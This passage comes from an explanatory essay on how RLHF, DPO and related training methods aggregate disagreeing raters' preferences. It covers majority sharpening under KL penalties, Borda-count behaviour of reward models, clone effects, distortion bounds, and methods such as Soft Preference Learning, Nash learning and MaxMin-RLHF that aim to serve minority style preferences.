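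*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty prevents collapse, because the optimum gives some probability to every answer that had some under the reference model. But the theorem still allows near-unanimity. A model that gives the short answer once in a million requests satisfies it, and the 20 raters would not notice answers that rare.

### How close real training comes to the optimum

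The formula assumes that the model can represent any set of probabilities and that training finds the best one, but real runs stop earlier. As short answers become rare, the model seldom writes one during training, so training has few chances to lower their probability further. In many runs, that probability will presumably never get near one in a million. But a run that stops at 99% long answers has still reduced the minority's style to one answer in a hundred.

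Companies can also deliberately stop training before the model has moved that far. Xiao and colleagues believe OpenAI has done this. They accept that stopping early reduces the bias, but object that training is still moving the model toward the wrong result.

Imperfect training can also leave less variety than the optimum would. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. Across a range of β values, all but one of the standard runs ended up giving only one answer. Most settled on 1, which the model had favoured from the start. Equal rewards should have left the starting odds unchanged, so the formula doesn't predict a run that settles on 2. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers a possible explanation. When a model cannot represent the optimum exactly, a small β can push it towards the few concentrated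 solutions it can reach. This prediction is qualitative, and the paper doesn't estimate the size of the effect.

Raheja and Pochhi point out that DPO's KL constraint holds only at the optimum and does not restrain the model during training, which makes overfitting easier. If the data contain only one vote on a pair, DPO can keep lowering its loss on that pair by widening the gap between the two answers without limit. Only opposing votes on similar pairs counteract this. DPO also learns from a fixed set of answers, and Raheja and Pochhi report that these must cover the possibilities broadly for it to reach the optimum. If a style rarely appears in the recorded pairs, its probability after training may be almost anything.

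The scale of the scores matters too, because the result depends on the gap divided by β. If a reward model has learned little about length and scores the long answer only 0.14 points higher, a β of 0.1 yields roughly the 80% that matches the raters' votes. A reward model that exaggerates the gap produces even more sharpening than the table shows. Xiao and colleagues suggest that β may partly correct for badly scaled scores. A published value of β alone therefore can't show what will happen to a minority style.

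Finally, two real answers seldom differ only in style. Suppose the short answer to some request gives a so much better explanation that its reward rises by two points. It now leads by 0.61, and at β = 0.1 the optimal model gives it more than 99% of the time. The model is nearly unanimous on each request, but a minority style can survive on requests where its answers are better on other grounds. When the answers are otherwise close in quality, users who prefer that style would still mostly get the majority's.

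### Soft Preference Learning

The KL penalty is the cross-entropy H(π, π_ref) minus the entropy H(π), so a single β sets the weight on both, though a company might want to control them separately. Entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over many answers. Cross-entropy is high when the model gives answers that are improbable under the reference model.

Slocum and colleagues separate them in a method they call Soft Preference Learning:

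maximise over π:  E[r(x, y)] + α·H(π) − β·H(π, π_ref)

If α equals β, this is ordinary RLHF. Raising α rewards variety without forcing the model closer to the reference model. For two answers, the optimal odds are now:

q/(1 − q) = (a/(1 − a))^(β/α) × (p/(1 − p))^(1/α)

At α = 1, the raters' odds are not sharpened, so if the reference model uses two styles equally, an 80/20 split among raters produces an 80/20 split in the trained model's output. A small β also reduces the reference model's influence. For example, if the reference model uses the plain style 5% of the time and 60% of raters prefer it, its share at α = 1 and β = 0.1 is 53%, fairly close to the 60% who prefer it.

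The researchers trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on HH-RLHF with β fixed at 0.1 and α between 0.1 and 1.1. They then generated 16 answers to each of 500 prompts and scored the answers for quality and variety. The obvious alternative is to train with DPO and raise the sampling temperature, which makes the choice of each word more random. Soft Preference Learning gave a better trade-off than this in all nine pairings of three quality measures with three variety measures, and it beat every sampling method they tried in six of the nine. At high temperatures, the DPO model's text soon turned into nonsense, while text from Soft Preference Learning degraded more gradually.

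But quality did fall as α approached 1, and the paper recommends a middle setting, which seriously limits the benefit to the minority. The paper's sample stories come from a model with α = 0.2 and are more varied than DPO's, which kept naming the doctor Amelia. For an 80/20 split, though, α = 0.2 still raises the odds to the fifth power, which cuts the minority's share to 0.1%. Even α = 0.5 gives only 6%. A modest increase in α can make a model's stories more varied while leaving a minority style almost as rare as before.

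Soft Preference Learning, which keeps answers more varied, beat standard DPO by 10% on the hardest problems in a set of school-level mathematics questions, with 128 attempts at each. Standard DPO did best on easy and medium problems, where repeated attempts add little because the first is usually right. A person asking a chatbot an ordinary question generally reads only one answer, so they don't benefit from variety across repeated attempts.

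### Preference matching

Xiao and colleagues ask which penalty would make the optimal model reproduce the raters' shares exactly. They derive the answer from a differential equation, and apart from terms that do not affect the optimum, it is just the entropy bonus with a weight of 1:

maximise over π:  E[r(x, y) − ln π(y | x)]

At the optimum, each answer's probability is proportional to exp(r), so the odds between any two answers are the same as in the Bradley–Terry model. The reference model no longer appears in the formula.

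In practice it proved useful. Most word sequences are gibberish, and a reward model not trained on gibberish may score it fairly well. OPT-1.3B trained with this objective had a perplexity of about 2,344, compared with about 7 under standard RLHF. Lower perplexity usually means more fluent text. A Llama-2-7B model trained the same way replied to one prompt by repeating a single word hundreds of times.

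Their practical version uses the entropy bonus only for text to which the reference model gives a probability above some cutoff, and applies the ordinary penalty below it. To test it, they measured how far each chat model's preferences between pairs of answers diverged from the reward model's, where zero is a perfect match. For Llama-2-7B the divergence fell from 2.23 under standard RLHF to 1.57, or 29%. For OPT-1.3B it fell from 1.16 to 0.68, or 41%. The OPT figures come from a run at β = 0.1, where the researchers sharpened the target by dividing the scores by β before matching them. At β = 1 the best improvement for OPT was 24%.

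The side effects matter more for style. In the Llama run with the 29% improvement, a method meant to protect minority preferences made answers less varied, with the entropy measure falling from 1.05 to 0.79. It also increased their average length from 108 to 254 tokens (words or word fragments), which would not suit people who want short, plain answers. The researchers suggest that the cutoff concentrates the model on text that is already probable. The length probably also increased because a bonus for spreading probability over many texts favours long texts, which vastly outnumber short ones.

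Other methods aim for variety among good answers without trying to match the raters' shares. GX-Chen and colleagues raise the reward of good answers that the reference model seldom gives, so that at the optimum every answer above a quality threshold is equally likely. In a test on chat prompts with Qwen3-1.7B, one version produced 4.6 distinct kinds of answer on average, against 3.9 for a standard method, and scored higher with a second reward model. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) changes which pairs the model learns from. It teaches the model to prefer the most unusual high-scoring answer to the most common low-scoring one. On a task of inventing fictional people, this gave up to 45.6% more variety in names, cities and occupations than a standard form of DPO.

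Whether either method helps the 20 raters would depend on the threshold for a "good" answer. Both methods apply it to the pooled score, on which the short answer trails by 1.39 points. If the short answer meets the threshold, the first method gives it half the answers, more than its share of the votes. If it doesn't, neither method helps these raters. None of the four papers tested whether people who prefer a less popular style were better served, and Xiao and colleagues' measure compares the chat model with a reward model, not with the raters.

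### Whether proportional shares are a sensible goal

Suppose first that all 100 people prefer the long answer and the 20 votes for the short one are mistakes. Sharpening then helps, because a model that always gives the long answer satisfies everyone, while a model that matches the votes gives them the worse answer a fifth of the time. Slocum and colleagues say of their own method that when disagreement is random error, giving extra weight to the majority works like a majority vote and removes some of the noise. They suggest this as one reason why quality fell at high α. Since real votes contain plenty of noise, a company that matched them exactly would reproduce many errors as if they were tastes.

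A score combines style with content, so a model that gives the short style 20% of the time because 20% of the votes favoured it would also give a wrong answer 20% of the time if 20% of raters had mistakenly preferred it. Xiao and colleagues would require matching outputs to vote shares only for prompts that have no single correct answer and depend on personal opinion or preference. That works for "suggest a drink", but a question about the boiling point of water has one correct answer and many acceptable styles. Matching would have to apply to the style part of the score and not the content part, and the two can't be separated in a single number.

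Now suppose the 20 are a real minority. A model that always writes long answers gives 80% of users what they want. A model that draws a style at random in proportion to the votes gives each of the 80 their preferred style 80% of the time and each of the 20 theirs 20% of the time. On average, users get the style they want 68% of the time. Matching makes the model worse for the majority, and the minority still gets the wrong style in four answers out of five. The style would also change unpredictably from one answer to the next, which might annoy both groups.

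The case for proportional shares is stronger for opinions than for interaction styles, and much of it began with opinions. Slocum and colleagues use a survey question about reducing income inequality, with 55% of people choosing one policy and the rest divided among three others. Xiao and colleagues imagine a restaurant chain that asks a model whether to add a vegan dish or a spicy meat dish. Someone who samples a model many times to learn what a population thinks needs the proportions to be right, but few people use a chatbot to learn how common a style preference is. A single answer can also describe several opinions and how common each is, but it can hardly be both terse and expansive.

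Random variation helps the minority somewhat if users can ask for another draft. With proportional shares, a user who wants the short style has a 67% chance of seeing it at least once in five drafts. With the sharpened model at β = 0.1, the chance is about one in 200,000. Asking for repeated drafts is an inefficient way to get a short, plain answer, but it suits people who were going to compare several drafts anyway, such as someone choosing an opening for a speech.

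The variety in a model's answers also affects what raters can choose between later. Companies often collect new comparisons using answers from the current model, and Lanchantin and colleagues warn that when a model trains on its own output, the training data become less diverse along with the model. In their experiments, models trained with DPO lost more variety when they used fresh answers than when they used a fixed set. If a model still writes short answers a fifth of the time, some pairs will offer raters both a short answer and a long one, but once nearly every answer is long, raters who prefer short ones will rarely get to vote for one.

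## Which style wins when raters disagree

The mix of answers that raters compare affects their chance to vote for a favourite, and it can also change which style the reward model scores highest, even if nobody's tastes change. With two styles, the one with more votes always gets the higher score. With three or more, a standard reward model can give its top score to a style that most raters reject in a direct comparison. Even so, people often assume that majorities decide in general. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), for example, likens reward-based RLHF to a rule that picks the option with the most majority wins.

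### Long, medium and short

Suppose raters compare long, medium and short answers of equal quality. Sixty per cent rank long first, medium second and short last. The other 40% rank medium first, short second and long last. Everyone votes according to their ranking, and every pair of styles comes up equally often.

| Style | Wins against long | Wins against medium | Wins against short | Average (Borda score) |
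|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | – | 60% | 60% | 0.60 |
| Medium | 40% | – | 100% | 0.70 |
| Short | 40% | 0% | – | 0.20 |

Long beats each of the other styles 60 to 40, so a majority vote would choose it. Medium still has the higher average, because everyone prefers it to short. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these votes ranks the styles in the same order as the averages, with medium 0.31 points above long and 1.55 above short. It predicts that raters will choose medium over long 58% of the time, but they actually do so 40% of the time. No three scores can reproduce all the percentages in the table, and the fitted scores come closest. Because optimisation amplifies small leads, a chat model that started with equal shares of the three styles would give medium answers about 95% of the time at β = 0.1.

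If the company leaves short answers out of the comparisons, only the 60/40 vote remains and long wins, although no rater has changed their mind about long and medium. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives the same example with five people and three colours. Red wins because everyone ranks it first or second, and blue loses although three of the five people rank it first. The paper calls this result counterintuitive.

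The winning style here is the favourite of the 40%, so pooled training does not always favour the majority, but it doesn't reliably protect minorities either. In the earlier example, 80 raters want long answers and 20 want short ones. If we add a medium style that all 100 rank second, long scores 0.80, medium 0.50 and short 0.20. Long still wins, so the 20 get the style they like least.

### Why the scores follow the Borda count

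Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the match between scores and averages holds in general. With enough votes, the reward model ranks answers by Borda score, provided it can give every answer its own score and raters compare every pair equally often. Halpern and colleagues trace the key equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on tournament results.

The proof depends on what training does to a single score. If raters choose an answer more often than the model predicts, raising its score improves the fit. If they choose it less often, lowering the score does. At the best fit neither change helps, so every answer A satisfies:

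average over B of P(A ≻ B) = average over B of 1 / [1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))]

The left-hand side is A's Borda score, and the right-hand side is the model's predicted average win rate for A. Both averages are over all the answers, with A against itself counting as a half. The right-hand side depends on A only through r(A) and rises with it, so an answer with a higher Borda score must also have a higher r. The model can be wrong about a particular pair, such as long and medium, and still be right about each answer's average.

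Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this rule gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. In the three-style example, supporters of long answers could claim to prefer short answers to medium ones. If slightly more than a third of them did this, medium's score would fall below 0.60 and long would win. Users who rate answers in an app they rely on might misreport for this reason, but paid contractors have little reason to.

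### Broad appeal and blandness

In a hypothetical pool of raters, a third like terse answers best, a third like chatty ones and a third like heavily formatted ones. All of them rank a plain, middling style second, and each group is evenly split on the order of the remaining two. The middling style wins with a Borda score of 0.67, against 0.44 for each of the favourites, although no rater ranks it first.

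A style that divides people does badly under Borda count. If 45% of raters rank a blunt style first and 55% rank it last, it scores 0.45. Borda scores always average 0.5 across the options, so at least one other style must score higher. If raters named only their favourite, the blunt style might win easily, because its rivals would split the remaining votes. As Halpern and colleagues describe it, the usual criticism of Borda count is that it can favour bland options over distinctive ones that attract both strong support and strong opposition.

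*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) applies the criticism to chat models and suggests that when they feel like "the safe average", the training loss may be partly responsible, along with safety training. This is a prediction from the theory. Testing it would require training several models on the same votes with different rules and comparing their answers. Like Borda count, majority vote can reward broad appeal. In the example with three groups, the middling style would win a majority vote because two-thirds of raters prefer it to each of the others.

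### Near-copies in the sample

Styles do not appear equally often in real data. Raters usually compare answers that a model wrote, and the model may write many answers in one style and few in another. The Borda average then depends on how many of each were in the sample.

In the three-style example, medium comes first only if short answers make up more than a fifth of the sample. With one answer in each style, a third of the sample is short, and medium wins. If the company adds three lightly reworded copies of the long answer, a sixth is short, and long wins. Adding three copies of the medium answer instead also makes long win, because long beats each added copy 60 to 40.

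Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that, under standard reward training, adding an answer almost identical to an existing one can noticeably change the scores, however close the copy is. In their example, a language model wrote answers to the request "Describe Paris" and also played three types of rater, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Descriptions that focused on romance got the highest average score in the original dataset, but those that focused on art came first after the researchers added near-copies. The researchers built this example to show the effect, and say that it does not show how often near-copies cause trouble in practice.

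Their remedy gives each answer a weight, w, and multiplies every comparison's contribution to the loss by the weights of both answers. The reward model then ranks answers by a weighted Borda score:

weighted score of A = sum over B of w(B) · P(A ≻ B)

The method represents each answer as a point in a space of possible answers and weights it by the share of the space that lies closer to it than to any other answer in the sample. Near-copies therefore divide one region between them. In the paper's illustration, three answers sit at corners of a square, and one of them has a weight of 0.375. Adding a near-copy of that answer brings the pair's combined weight to 0.42 and changes the other answers' weights only slightly. Procaccia and colleagues prove that adding near-copies also changes the scores only slightly, provided raters' preferences vary gradually across the space. In the Paris test,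 the weighted version gave roughly the same scores with and without the copies.

The designer still has to decide which answers count as similar and how far the space of possible answers extends. Both choices strongly affect which style wins. Many text representations mainly capture subject matter, so one might treat a terse answer and a chatty answer with the same content as near-copies, and the two styles would then share a single weight. In the three-style example, medium wins if the region for short answers has more than a fifth of the total weight, and otherwise it loses or ties. The method keeps accidental duplicates from deciding the result, but someone must still decide how much of the space belongs to short answers.

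### Taking a majority vote first

Many companies fit the reward model to majority labels, which changes how it ranks styles. If the panel voting on each pair is large enough to reflect the whole population, every label comparing long with medium favors long, and the reward model ranks styles by how many of these pairwise majority votes they win. Voting theorists call this the Copeland rule. In the example, long ranks first with two wins, medium second with one and short last with none.

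Real panels are small, so their majorities vary from one panel to the next. A random panel of three prefers long to medium 65% of the time, but medium still leads by 0.68 to 0.65. With panels of five, long wins by 0.68 to 0.66. A company could therefore change its model's default style by using five raters per comparison instead of three.

Majority labels also hide the size of each majority. With large panels, the label comes out the same every time whether raters split 60/40 or 99/1. The reward model then learns a far larger gap between the two styles' scores than a 60/40 split justifies.

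*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result that RLHF does respect majorities when each comparison has only one rater, which seems to contradict the Borda theorem. This is probably because a single vote is automatically the majority for its pair, so the data have the same all-or-nothing form as majority labels. But that vote may differ from the population's majority. And if the reward model learns about length from thousands of similar pairs with one vote each, it will effectively recover the 60/40 split and behave much as the Borda theorem predicts.

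*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) measures how much disagreement majority labels hide in HateXplain, a dataset in which three crowdworkers label each post as hateful, offensive or normal. The three disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts, so majority labels discard at least 16% of all judgements. Raters also highlighted the words behind their decisions. When two of them disagreed about whether a post was hateful or merely offensive, their highlighted words overlapped by at least half in 58% of cases, so careless reading probably doesn't explain most of the disagreement.

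The effect on trained models is less clear. On disputed posts, a classifier trained on majority labels agreed with the majority 58% of the time and with a dissenting rater 29% of the time, the same two-to-one ratio as a split panel of three. Training on the proportions of votes barely changed these figures. It did lower the classifier's average confidence in its mistakes from 71% to 65% on posts that raters had split between hateful and offensive. Muhumuza and colleagues studied content rather than style and did not test RLHF, but the labels would lose information about style in the same way.

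Some methods are designed to follow majorities. Nash learning from human feedback trains a chat model on pairwise preferences without first turning them into scores. Halpern and colleagues explain that, without a KL penalty, this method always gives the answer that beats every other by majority vote, if there is one. In the three-style example, it would always give long answers, which 40% of raters rank last. If the majorities form a cycle, with long beating medium, medium beating short and short beating long, it mixes the styles.

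### How a unanimous preference can lose

The Borda theorem assumes that the reward model can give every answer its own score. Real reward models have to score answers outside their training data, so they calculate scores from features of the text, and correcting one score changes many others. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, prove that this can reverse a preference that every rater shares. Their theorem covers reward models that add up weighted features and are trained with any of a broad class of losses that includes Bradley–Terry.

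Their construction can be adapted to style by supposing that an answer's only features are length and warmth. A long answer has length 3 and warmth 1, a medium one has length 2 and warmth 1, and a short one has length 1 and warmth 0. Sixty per cent of raters rank the answers from longest to shortest, and 40% rank them in reverse. The best fit spaces the three scores evenly, which length alone can do, so length gets a weight of about 0.27 per unit and warmth gets zero.

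Suppose the data also include a slightly altered copy of each answer. Every copy is 0.02 units shorter than its original, and the copy of the short answer is also 0.01 units warmer. The 40% care only about brevity, so they prefer the short answer's copy to its original. The 60% like length but value warmth three times as much, so they prefer that copy too. Differences this small hardly affect the fit, so the weights stay close to 0.27 for length and zero for warmth. The reward model therefore scores the short answer's copy below its original because it is shorter, even though every rater prefers the copy.

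Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, compare the weights to a limited budget. When raters disagree, large score gaps incur a high loss because some votes will always contradict them. The fit puts its limited weight on differences that are large or come up often. A heated disagreement about length can therefore override a mild preference for warmth that everyone shares.

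A more flexible reward model does not necessarily solve the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity can still fail when the score is a polynomial of any fixed degree or comes from a small neural network with one hidden layer of fixed width. They also show that unanimity holds for simple weighted sums if the comparisons cover all directions of difference evenly and the differences are equally large. This condition is idealised, but it suggests that a company could reduce the risk by choosing its pairs carefully, for example by including many that differ in warmth but hardly at all in length.

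Ge and colleagues prove that any rule using only majority preferences can also reverse a unanimous preference if its scores must be weighted sums of the answers' features. Their solution ranks answers from the top down. At each step, it picks the answer with the most majority wins among those the features allow in that position, and it never places an answer above one that everybody prefers.

*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) measured how often such reversals occur with real rankings. The data came from the Habermas Machine project, in which each person in a group of five ranked four AI-written statements on a topic. Across samples of 500 groups, a weighted-sum Bradley–Terry model reversed 2.2% of the unanimous preferences and 22.7% of the other majority preferences. A method designed to avoid reversals cut these rates to 0.4% and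 1.7%.

The 2.2% rate shows that unanimity failures aren't only theoretical, though they were uncommon even with a fairly simple model. Companies usually train the features along with the weights, which makes the reward model more flexible. The 22.7% rate is harder to interpret because Borda count can overrule a majority even when the reward model has unlimited capacity. Both rates apply to the rankings used to fit the model, so they don't show how well either method would score new answers.

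### The case for a compromise default

A company has to choose a default style for users it knows nothing about. In the three-style example, a long default gives 60% of users their favourite and the other 40% the style they like least. A medium default gives 40% their favourite and everyone else their second choice. If users mind getting their last choice much more than getting their second, medium is the better default, even though a majority would vote against it. The rankings alone can't show whether this is true, because they don't record how much users mind.

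Halpern and colleagues give a numerical version of the same choice. One answer is worth 2 to everybody, and another is worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. Both average 2, but multiplying people's benefits instead of adding them ranks the first answer higher, because 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1. Someone who thinks an assistant should avoid serving some users very badly has a reason to accept a slightly duller answer for the others.

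Under Borda count, a compromise wins only if raters regularly choose it over other answers. If medium answers were too long for some raters and too thin for others, both groups would rank them low and their score would fall. A medium default also does little harm to users who find several styles acceptable, as Chua and colleagues' participants often did.

The defence that a default style is a broadly acceptable compromise is weaker if the comparisons left out styles that people want, since adding or removing a style can change the winner. A company that makes this defence should be able to show which styles raters saw. Some users want a style that most people dislike, such as very blunt criticism of their writing. A compromise default will rarely suit them, and more votes from people like them won't change that while most raters still rank the style last.

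Finally, the argument applies only when the user's preferences are unknown. If someone asks for two plain sentences, the model should not give them a medium answer just because few people object to one. The reward model can learn this difference only if the training comparisons include enough requests that specify a style, and raters who favor answers that follow them.

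## Whether a small group's strong preferences can be counted

Suppose an assistant opens every answer with a line or two of small talk. Of 100 users, 80 mildly enjoy this and 20 can't stand it. If each of the 80 gains 1 unit of welfare and each of the 20 loses 10, the small talk lowers average welfare by 1.2 (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2). Yet it wins the vote by 80 to 20, and optimisation then makes it nearly universal.

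The college chatbot that stops mentioning the Pell Grant fails in the same way. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that telling every student about the grant has the higher average benefit, since low-income students gain a great deal and the others are only slightly inconvenienced. The company can't learn this average from votes, but it could by asking students to rate how much each answer helped them and fitting a model to those ratings by least squares.

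### How much intensity gets into the votes

A rater who hates small talk and a rater who barely notices it each have one vote per comparison. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that an answer's Borda score, which determines how a standard reward model ranks it, equals the share of answers each person values less, averaged over people. A person's least favorite answer therefore counts the same whether they hate it or like it only slightly less than the rest.

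Some intensity still gets through, because people are less consistent when they care less, as the small test with users' own ChatGPT histories suggested. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, build this into their model of raters by giving each person a private Bradley–Terry formula:

P(person i picks A over B) = 1 / [1 + exp(−η · (u_i(A) − u_i(B)))]

Here u_i(A) is the value of answer A to person i, on a scale from 0 to 1, and η sets how closely choices follow values. (Gölz and colleagues call this number β, but it has nothing to do with the KL penalty.) On this scale, small talk gives each of the 80 a gain of 0.1 and each of the 20 a loss of 1. The result of the vote then depends on how careful people are:

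| How often people pick an answer worth 0 over one worth 1 | η | Votes for small talk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 time in 100 | 4.6 | 49% |
| 1 time in 22,000 | 10 | 58% |
| Never | infinite | 80% |

In the first row, the 80 care so little that they vote against small talk 39% of the time, while the 20 almost never vote for it. The plain style narrowly wins, which is the better result for the average user. But once the 20 always vote against small talk, it makes no difference whether they lose 10 or 1,000, and small talk wins whenever the 80 vote for it more than 62.5% of the time.

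Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that comparisons rank answers by average welfare when people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer. This condition may roughly hold for two competent explanations that differ in many small ways. It is unlikely to hold for small talk or blunt criticism, which divide people more than a plain answer does.

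In *MixDPO*, Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026) try to infer how strong preferences are from ordinary comparisons. They argue that standard DPO lets frequent, weak preferences outweigh rare, strong ones. Their version treats the strength of a preference as a random quantity and learns its distribution during training. They report an 11.2-point gain in overall performance for a small model, Pythia-2.8B. On PRISM, the trained models also favoured raters' chosen answers by a wider margin, averaged over demographic subgroups. However, the method learns one distribution for the whole dataset and never observes the strength of any particular vote, so twenty votes against small talk have the same effect on training whether the voters hated it or were slightly bored.

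### What one comparison per rater cannot reveal

If each person votes once, a population in which nobody cares about small talk splits 50/50, and so does one in which half the people love it and half hate it. Halpern and colleagues use this contrast to explain why single comparisons can't support a welfare measure that favours broadly acceptable answers over divisive ones. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no method of turning such comparisons into one score per answer can always recover the ranking by average welfare, even with unlimited data.

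A second comparison from the same person helps show how strong their preference is, because people with strong tastes rarely contradict their first vote, while indifferent people often do. Halpern and colleagues describe work by two other teams showing that, with some assumptions about how tastes vary, two comparisons per rater are enough to identify the full mix of types in a population. A company could then optimise any welfare measure it chose. Asking people to pick the best of three answers can reveal almost as much, and the time they take to decide may also indicate how strongly they feel.

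Someone who always picks the plain answer might do so out of habit and have only a weak preference for it. A better second question would make the rater give something up, for example by pairing a plain answer that has a weaker explanation with a chatty answer that has a better one. A rater who still picks the plain answer cares about style at least as much as about that difference in quality. These methods work only if the company records which votes came from the same person, which pooled data leave out.

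Numerical ratings are the obvious alternative, but the repeated ratings in PRISM showed how noisy they can be. People also use scales differently, so someone who gives an 80 may be less enthusiastic than someone who gives a 60.

### How far the average can fall

Voting theorists use the term "distortion" for the welfare lost by choosing from votes instead of from people's actual values. Gölz and colleagues apply it to preference training:

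distortion = (best achievable average value) / (average value of the trained model's answers)

Distortion measures the worst case over all possible populations. A distortion of 1 means that training always finds the best model for the average user, and a distortion of 2 means that users could get, on average, half the value that the best model would have given them.

With one comparison per person, no method can guarantee a distortion below

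(η/2) · (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η))

however many people vote. For people who pick an answer worth 0 over one worth 1 about 1% of the time, this is 2.34. To see why some loss is unavoidable, suppose one style is worth 1 to 10% of users and nothing to everyone else. Each of many other styles is worth 0.048 to the remaining 90% and nothing to the 10%. The 10% nearly always vote for their favourite, and the 90% care so little that they vote against it only 55% of the time. Every pair of styles then ties. Nothing in the votes distinguishes the minority's favourite from the others, although its average value is 0.10 and theirs is 0.043.

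Ordinary RLHF does worse than this minimum. Without a KL penalty, its distortion for the same raters is above 2.34 and at most about 5.5. As η rises, the distortion grows at least linearly and at most quadratically. In the worst case, the average user could therefore get less than half of what was possible, and perhaps less than a fifth.

Gölz and colleagues prove that adding a KL limit can make RLHF's distortion grow exponentially with η. Their construction can be adapted to style. Suppose 96% of users value a heavily formatted answer at 1, a plain one at 0.22 and a jokey one at 0, while the other 4% value only the jokey answer, at 1. The company uses comparisons of another model's answers, and nearly all of them include a formatted answer. At η = 4.6, jokey answers beat formatted ones 4.9% of the time and plain answers beat them 4.6% of the time, so the reward model scores jokey answers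 slightly higher than plain ones. When raters compare the two directly, 70% prefer the plain answer, but such pairs are too rare to affect the fit.

Suppose the company's own model almost never writes formatted answers, so the KL limit keeps training from shifting to them. Training can still move freely between the other two styles, and it moves nearly everything to the jokey style, which gives an average value of 0.04 instead of 0.21. The minority gets what it wants, and the majority is worse off. Distortion measures the loss to the average user, regardless of which group bears that loss.

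The example depends on comparing answers that differ greatly from those the reference model writes. A company that collects votes on its own model's answers is safer, although Gölz and colleagues leave open how much. They also prove that RLHF's distortion has no upper limit if the two answers in a pair are not drawn independently, for instance when the company compares some styles mostly with each other.

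### Nash learning from human feedback

Nash learning has the best distortion guarantee that Gölz and colleagues' lower bound allows. It replaces the reward model with a model that reads two answers and predicts what share of raters would prefer the first. Two copies of the chat model then play a game in which both answer the same request, and each is scored by the share of raters predicted to prefer its answer. The company keeps training the chat model against versions of itself, with a KL penalty on both players, to approach an equilibrium where no permitted opponent would win more than half the votes on average.

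At the equilibrium, the trained model gets at least half the votes even against the permitted model that is best for the average user. The formula for raters' choices limits how badly votes can misrepresent people's values, so the trained model can't be much worse than that model. The guarantee is 2.34 at η = 4.6, and it holds for any reference model, any KL limit and any way of choosing pairs that gives every pair some chance of appearing.

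But Nash learning doesn't specially protect the 20 users who hate small talk, because without a KL penalty it always gives an answer that beats every other by majority. If small talk gets 58% of the vote, as in the second row of the table above, every answer will include it. The average value is then 0.08 instead of a possible 0.20, a ratio of 2.5. This is well within the guarantee, which weakens to about 5 for such careful raters and disappears for people who always vote for what they prefer.

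### Training for the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, take a different approach and train the model for whichever group it serves worst. They begin with what they call an impossibility result. For any group of raters, they define an alignment gap: how much better a model trained only on that group's preferences would do, judged by the group's own scores. They prove that ordinary RLHF leaves a gap above zero for a group whose preferences stand out from everyone else's. The lower bound rises as the group becomes more distinctive, as its share of the raters falls and as the KL penalty weakens. (The last step of the published proof leaves one factor unsquared, so the stated bound is somewhat too strong, but it still points the same way.)

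"Impossibility" is a strong word for this limit. If two groups want opposite styles, no single model can be ideal for both, however many reward models it learns from. The method of Chakraborty and colleagues also produces a single model, so it can only change how far that model falls short for each group.

Their algorithm has two stages. The first sorts raters into a fixed number of groups, each with its own reward model. It assigns every rater to the reward model that best predicts their votes, refits each reward model to its assigned raters, and repeats until the groups stop changing. The second stage trains the chat model. At each step, it calculates the average score that each group's reward model gives the chat model's current answers, then updates the chat model to raise the lowest average. Since the first stage relies on several votes from each rater, the company must record who cast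 each vote.

In a small test with GPT-2, 80% of simulated raters preferred film reviews with positive sentiment and 20% preferred short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive but wordy reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. This was a fairly easy case because the majority didn't care about length and the minority didn't care about sentiment, so a short, positive review satisfied both groups.

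A larger test with Tulu2-7B used GPT-4 to simulate two groups with opposing preferences. One group wanted answers that an elementary school pupil could follow, and the other wanted answers that only a PhD student in the field would understand. When the groups were the same size, a single reward model predicted 67% of the first group's choices and 70% of the second's. When the first group was ten times larger, the reward model predicted 72% of its choices and only 42% of the minority's, which is worse than chance.

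GPT-4 then compared the trained chat models' answers with the original model's on 50 prompts. It judged each comparison once according to each group's taste, which gave these win rates:

| Opposing styles | MaxMin-RLHF | One reward model, equal groups | One reward model, first group ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary / PhD level | 57.5% / 60.0% | 56.0% / 52.0% | 55.1% / 45.1% |
| Concise / very informative | 54.5% / 56.0% | 53.7% / 54.0% | 54.0% / 46.0% |
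| Friendly / unfriendly | 57.8% / 55.6% | 55.9% / 52.6% | 56.0% / 45.0% |

MaxMin-RLHF does best for the second group in every row, beating the unbalanced case by about 10 to 15 points. However, Chakraborty and colleagues say their grouping stage starts from an even mix of raters, so the middle column is probably the fairer comparison. The advantage over that column is 2 to 8 points. With only 50 prompts, each figure has a standard error of about 7 points.

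The win rates also don't show that either group got its style, since a group can prefer the MaxMin model to the original without getting the style it wants. A reply can hardly be both friendly and unfriendly, yet the MaxMin model beat the original by both standards. It may have become better in ways that both groups valued, or moved to a tone that neither minded much.

### When the worst-off group is also small

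A reward model for a small group has little preference data to learn from. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026) repeated the film-review test with minorities of 1% to 20%. As the minority shrank, MaxMin-RLHF served it less well, because the method targeted the right group but estimated its preferences poorly. The two groups reached rough parity only when the minority's share was about 20%.

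Their remedy is to train a common layer on the comparisons from all the groups. This layer represents a modest number of traits, such as brevity or correctness, so each group needs only its own set of weights for how much it values each trait. In the theoretical analysis, the bound on the estimation error shrinks with the square root of the total number of comparisons, instead of the square root of the group's own number.

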